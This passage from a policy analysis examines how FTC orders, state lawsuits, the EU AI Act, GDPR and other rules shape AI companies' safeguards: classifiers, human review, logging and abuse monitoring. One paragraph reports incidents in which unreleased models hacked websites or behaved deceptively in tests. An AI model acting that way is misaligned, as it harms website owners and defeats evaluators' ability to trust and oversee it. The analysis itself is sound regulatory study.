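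On October 26, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law.

The FTC can compare what a company promised with what it did by asking for both marketing materials and safeguarding records. OpenAI, for instance, publicly promises stronger protections for logged-out users. If it removed them to save compute but left the promise on its website, the FTC could call that deceptive. Deception would be harder to show if a company never described the safeguard or deleted the promise before making the cut. The FTC would then have to show that the cut was unfair, meaning it was likely to cause substantial harm that consumers could not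 reasonably avoid and that the benefits did not outweigh.

For a first offence, the FTC usually obtains an order governing the company's future conduct rather than a fine. Breaking the order can lead to large penalties. Such an order can require a company to maintain a specific safeguard for years, but it may not ensure that people keep doing the work. Meta planned to automate most of the privacy reviews required by its agreement with the FTC.

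A newer federal mandate requires companies across the AI industry to notify the administration's Super Intelligence Force of incidents immediately and fix them. The Force, which the FTC's chair helps to lead, announced the mandate in early October, after incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. The mandate applies after a failure, so a company could comply without having enough staff to prevent the next one.

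### Lawsuits as a price on failure

Lawsuits can make a failure much more expensive for a company, although they do not specify which safeguards it must run. On October 14, 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims about harmful products. The complaints also cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research, so a promise that no safety law enforces can still be used as evidence that a company misled the public.

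*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June and British Columbia followed in September. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them.

In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram, which also required stronger safety measures (Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). An AI company that risked a loss of that size could justify employing the 9,000 reviewers in the earlier example, at a cost of $374 million a year, if they reduced the yearly chance of the loss by just over two percentage points.

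OpenAI may never face a bill like Meta's, since nearly every state joined that settlement, while nine have sued OpenAI. Courts also haven't settled whether existing law makes an AI developer responsible for what users do after talking to a chatbot. Families suing OpenAI over suicides were still arguing that question in a San Francisco court in December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*.

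Liability can also discourage a company from looking for harm. OpenAI ran a classifier on Adam Raine's messages, which allowed his parents to allege that the company had flagged 377 of them. A company without a classifier would have had no count to disclose. Courts can reduce this incentive by treating a failure to look for harm as negligence in itself, but until they do, lawyers may advise a company to detect only what it is prepared to act on.

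### Four types of duty

These laws impose four types of duty on companies: to disclose information, to follow their own published plans, to maintain a stated capacity, and to achieve a result. The table shows the most relevant duties for each safeguard at a general-purpose AI company.

| Safeguard | Disclose | Follow its own plan | Maintain a stated capacity | Achieve a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
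| Classifiers | Describe protections against catastrophic risks (SB 53) | Yes, if the plan includes them | No minimum coverage or accuracy | Reduce systemic risks (AI Act) |
| Human review | No count of reviewers or unread flags | Yes, if the plan includes it | None | Only indirectly, through lawsuits |
| Logging | State how long data is kept (privacy law) | Yes, if the plan includes it | Six months of event logs, for high-risk systems only, from December 2027 | None |
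| Abuse monitoring | Report serious incidents | Yes, if the plan includes it | "Appropriate" resources under the EU code, with no figure | Reduce systemic risks (AI Act) |

**Disclosure** makes large cuts to safeguards visible, as the EU's staffing reports did at TikTok. It is less useful for detecting a safeguard that hasn't grown with traffic, because readers also need to know the workload. No law in the table requires an AI company to report how many reviewers it has or how many conversations it flags.

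A duty to follow a published plan suits safeguards that a company is already proud of, such as Anthropic's classifiers against chemical and biological weapons. It is poorly suited to human review of suicidal users, because the companies' frameworks deal mainly with catastrophes. The main danger is that the law encourages vague plans, since a precise plan exposes a company to more legal risk.

A requirement to maintain a stated capacity would protect human review and logging best, because both depend on a quantity that outsiders can check, such as the number of days a company keeps its data. AI laws use this type of requirement least. SB 243 comes close by requiring operators to maintain a protocol, but a single automatic message with a crisis line number might satisfy much of that requirement.

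A legal duty to achieve a result lets a company choose the cheapest method that works. Such duties suit classifiers, whose performance a regulator can measure with test attacks. They are harder to apply to investigations, because nobody knows how many criminal networks there were to find. To enforce the AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risks, a regulator must also prove that the remaining risk is too high, which may take years if the harm is rare.

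### Where privacy law pulls the other way

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a specific purpose for personal data, collect no more than it needs, and delete the data once that purpose no longer requires it. Users can often ask for deletion sooner. The rules are stricter for health information, which a conversation about suicide is likely to contain. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

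The GDPR does not ban safety logs or set a maximum number of days for keeping them. A provider can argue that it needs 30 days to detect linked attacks, and it has a stronger argument for keeping a flagged conversation longer than an ordinary one. Keeping everything for a year in case a classifier proves faulty is much harder to justify. But Anthropic needed old transcripts to check the eleven months when its biology classifiers were off for some contractors.

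When a hospital in the EU sends patients' data to an AI provider, the hospital is normally the "controller", which decides how to use the data, and the provider is a "processor", which must follow the hospital's instructions. If the provider decides on its own to keep the prompts and search them for misuse, it may become a controller too and have to justify the storage itself. Regulated customers ask for zero data retention partly because it avoids this problem.

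American companies face the same conflict. The states suing OpenAI accuse it of failing to protect children and of collecting their data without proper consent. They also say it did not take appropriate steps to find out which users were children, although checking someone's age usually means collecting more information about them. The day before the states sued, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action over OpenAI's acquisition of children's data.

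Legislators could reduce the conflict between logging duties and data protection law by setting minimum and maximum retention periods for safety logs, limiting who can read them, and banning their use for training or advertising. The AI Act does only part of this. It sets a six-month minimum for high-risk systems, but data protection law prevails where the two conflict, so a company may still have to work out which duty is stronger.

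### Objections to stronger duties

One objection is that compliance costs fall hardest on small firms. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the European Commission estimates the extra cost for certain high-risk systems at €23,850 to €40,400 each. That amount would be negligible for OpenAI but roughly a twentieth of the profit of the small host in the earlier example, which makes $1 million a year.

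Lawmakers have exempted small companies or simplified their duties. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and a company that hosts someone else's open-weight model does not count as its developer. This spares small hosts the cost, but it also exempts companies that may never have built any monitoring. A lighter rule might require small hosts to run a free classifier and keep a working address for abuse reports, which would cost far less than an investigations team.

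A uniform rule can also help the companies that have to obey it. After Meta accepted new safety measures in its settlement, it quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. OpenAI likewise told the states that it wanted policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". Both companies were serving their own interests, but a safeguard does become less of a competitive disadvantage when rivals have to pay for it too.

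Critics also expect box-ticking. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the postponement allowed more time without fixing the problem. A company can spend money on documents that protect nobody. British law shows how this might happen. Ofcom must treat a provider as compliant if it implements every applicable measure in the codes (Ofcom's *Our approach to developing Codes measures*). This "safe harbour" gives companies certainty, but little legal reason to do more when a new kind of abuse appears.

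The best reply is to have outsiders check a sample of the work. In the EU, independent bodies hear users' disputes with platforms about moderation. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, published by eucrim, reports that in one period these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving services such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of resolved disputes. People mostly contest decisions they think are wrong, so this is not the platforms' overall error rate. But it is based on actual decisions, so a company cannot improve it by writing a longer policy.

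A more serious problem is that fixed staffing rules could force a company to keep paying people for work that software does better. In the first half of 2026, automated systems made 94.1% of TikTok's removals in the EU without human review. If those systems are accurate, a law that froze the number of moderators at the 2024 level would have wasted money and exposed more people to disturbing videos.

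A law could avoid this by setting the level of service instead of the number of employees. It might limit how often a company wrongly dismisses emergencies, whether people or software do the work. The company could then automate as fast as it could while staying within that limit. A few decisions would still need a person. The Digital Services Act, for example, already prohibits platforms from deciding users' appeals by automated means alone.
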